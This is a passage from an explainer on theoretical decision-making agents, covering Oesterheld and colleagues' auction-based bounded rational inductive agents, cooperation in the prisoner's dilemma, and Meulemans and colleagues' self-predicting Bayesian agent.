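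Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bid becomes the agent's estimate, and the agent follows the winner's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. This allowance shrinks over time but its total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again.

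Suppose the first hypothesis on the list keeps predicting a reward of 0.9 from an option that yields 0.5. Each time it wins at its full bid, it loses 0.4. Its allowance covers at most 17 such tests in the first 1,000 rounds and 34 in the first million. An agent that explored this option 1% of the time would try it about 10,000 times in a million rounds.

The tests can still be dangerous because the theory scores each choice only by its immediate reward. It doesn't count the choice's effect on later decisions, so a fatal experiment counts as just one bad round.

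The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If each of them takes at most a fixed multiple of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as you like. The agent needs some extra time because a hypothesis that could simulate it would recommend an option the agent doesn't choose and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it. A logical inductor has to be slower than its traders for a similar reason, but nobody has shown that it can come this close to their speed.

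### Digits of π as lottery tickets

Suppose that in round t the agent can take a fixed reward or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The fixed reward alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it should bet when the fixed reward is 0.3 and take the fixed reward when it is 0.6, which earns an average of 0.55 per round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA learns to do at least this well. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed reward and promises exactly that amount. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, about half of its tests of the bet pay 1, so the second hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test on average. The agent can't keep rejecting either hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 and 0.6 in the two kinds of round. The same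 argument works for promises closer to 0.5.

The theorem requires the rewards to be pseudorandom relative to the agent's computing power. The definition of pseudorandomness resembles the one for logical inductors, but it concerns an option's rewards instead of the truth of sentences.

A BRIA can also handle an option whose payoff depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. No agent could know every logical fact and always choose the better option here, because whichever option it chose, the other would be better. A BRIA only has to consider rewards it can receive. B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take A.

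### Two such agents in a game

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player gets 0.3 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so under standard game theory each should defect, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

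Defecting guarantees each player at least 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee with a single fixed action (a *folk theorem*). Cooperating in nearly every round is one such pattern.

Suppose the players cooperate in 90% of rounds and both estimate a reward of 0.5. They use the other rounds for tests, and neither ever tests defection in a round when the other cooperates. So when one player tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.8, the other player defects too. The first player receives only 0.3, the hypothesis loses 0.5, and the player has a reason to reject it.

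The second condition requires an agent to test a tempting option but lets it choose when, and the players in the proof coordinate their tests. The theorem therefore doesn't show that two separately designed BRIAs would cooperate. It also allows much worse results, such as both players defecting in 99% of rounds and cooperating in the rest, which gives each an average payoff of 0.304.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

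In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take a Bayesian approach. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learning about itself can change its beliefs about other agents.

This matters most when agents resemble each other. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma above and believes that the other player is 90% likely to make the same choice. Given that it cooperates, its expected reward is

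0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63,

and given that it defects, it is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37.

It therefore cooperates, and would at any probability above about 71%. This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which treats your own choice as evidence about the world. *Causal decision theory* counts only what your choice causes. It recommends defecting even against an exact copy of yourself, because your choice doesn't cause the copy's.

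Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs about similarity follow from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe that contains two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so it gets a larger weight in Solomonoff's scheme.

Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent whose predictions converge to the truth if the real universe is among its hypotheses. This realizability condition is harder to satisfy here because the hypotheses must include other agents that are predicting this one. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to make this possible.

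Even then, convergence covers only the actions and observations that occur, so it doesn't by itself correct a false belief about an action the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds almost optimally according to its own beliefs about the universe, but those beliefs can still include such errors.

### What each approach assumes

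| Agent | Computation | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's exploring agent | A program can run it, but it needs a logical inductor | The same kind of choice recurs forever, and the agent learns the results |
| BRIA | Slightly more time than its hypotheses need | Choices recur forever and may vary, but only the immediate reward counts |
| Meulemans and colleagues' universal agent | A reflective oracle, which no program can compute | Choices need not repeat, and the agent can plan ahead, but the true universe must be among its hypotheses |

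A BRIA is the most realistic of these for an agent that models only part of its world. It needs only hypotheses about which option to take and how much reward that option will bring, not a model of the world. But it has no coherent beliefs about anything else, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could provide them. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that randomizes its actions.

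Neither a BRIA nor an agent with a logical inductor has any guarantee for a single decision. Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent must eventually treat the remote binary digits of π as even bets, but it may begin with any odds.
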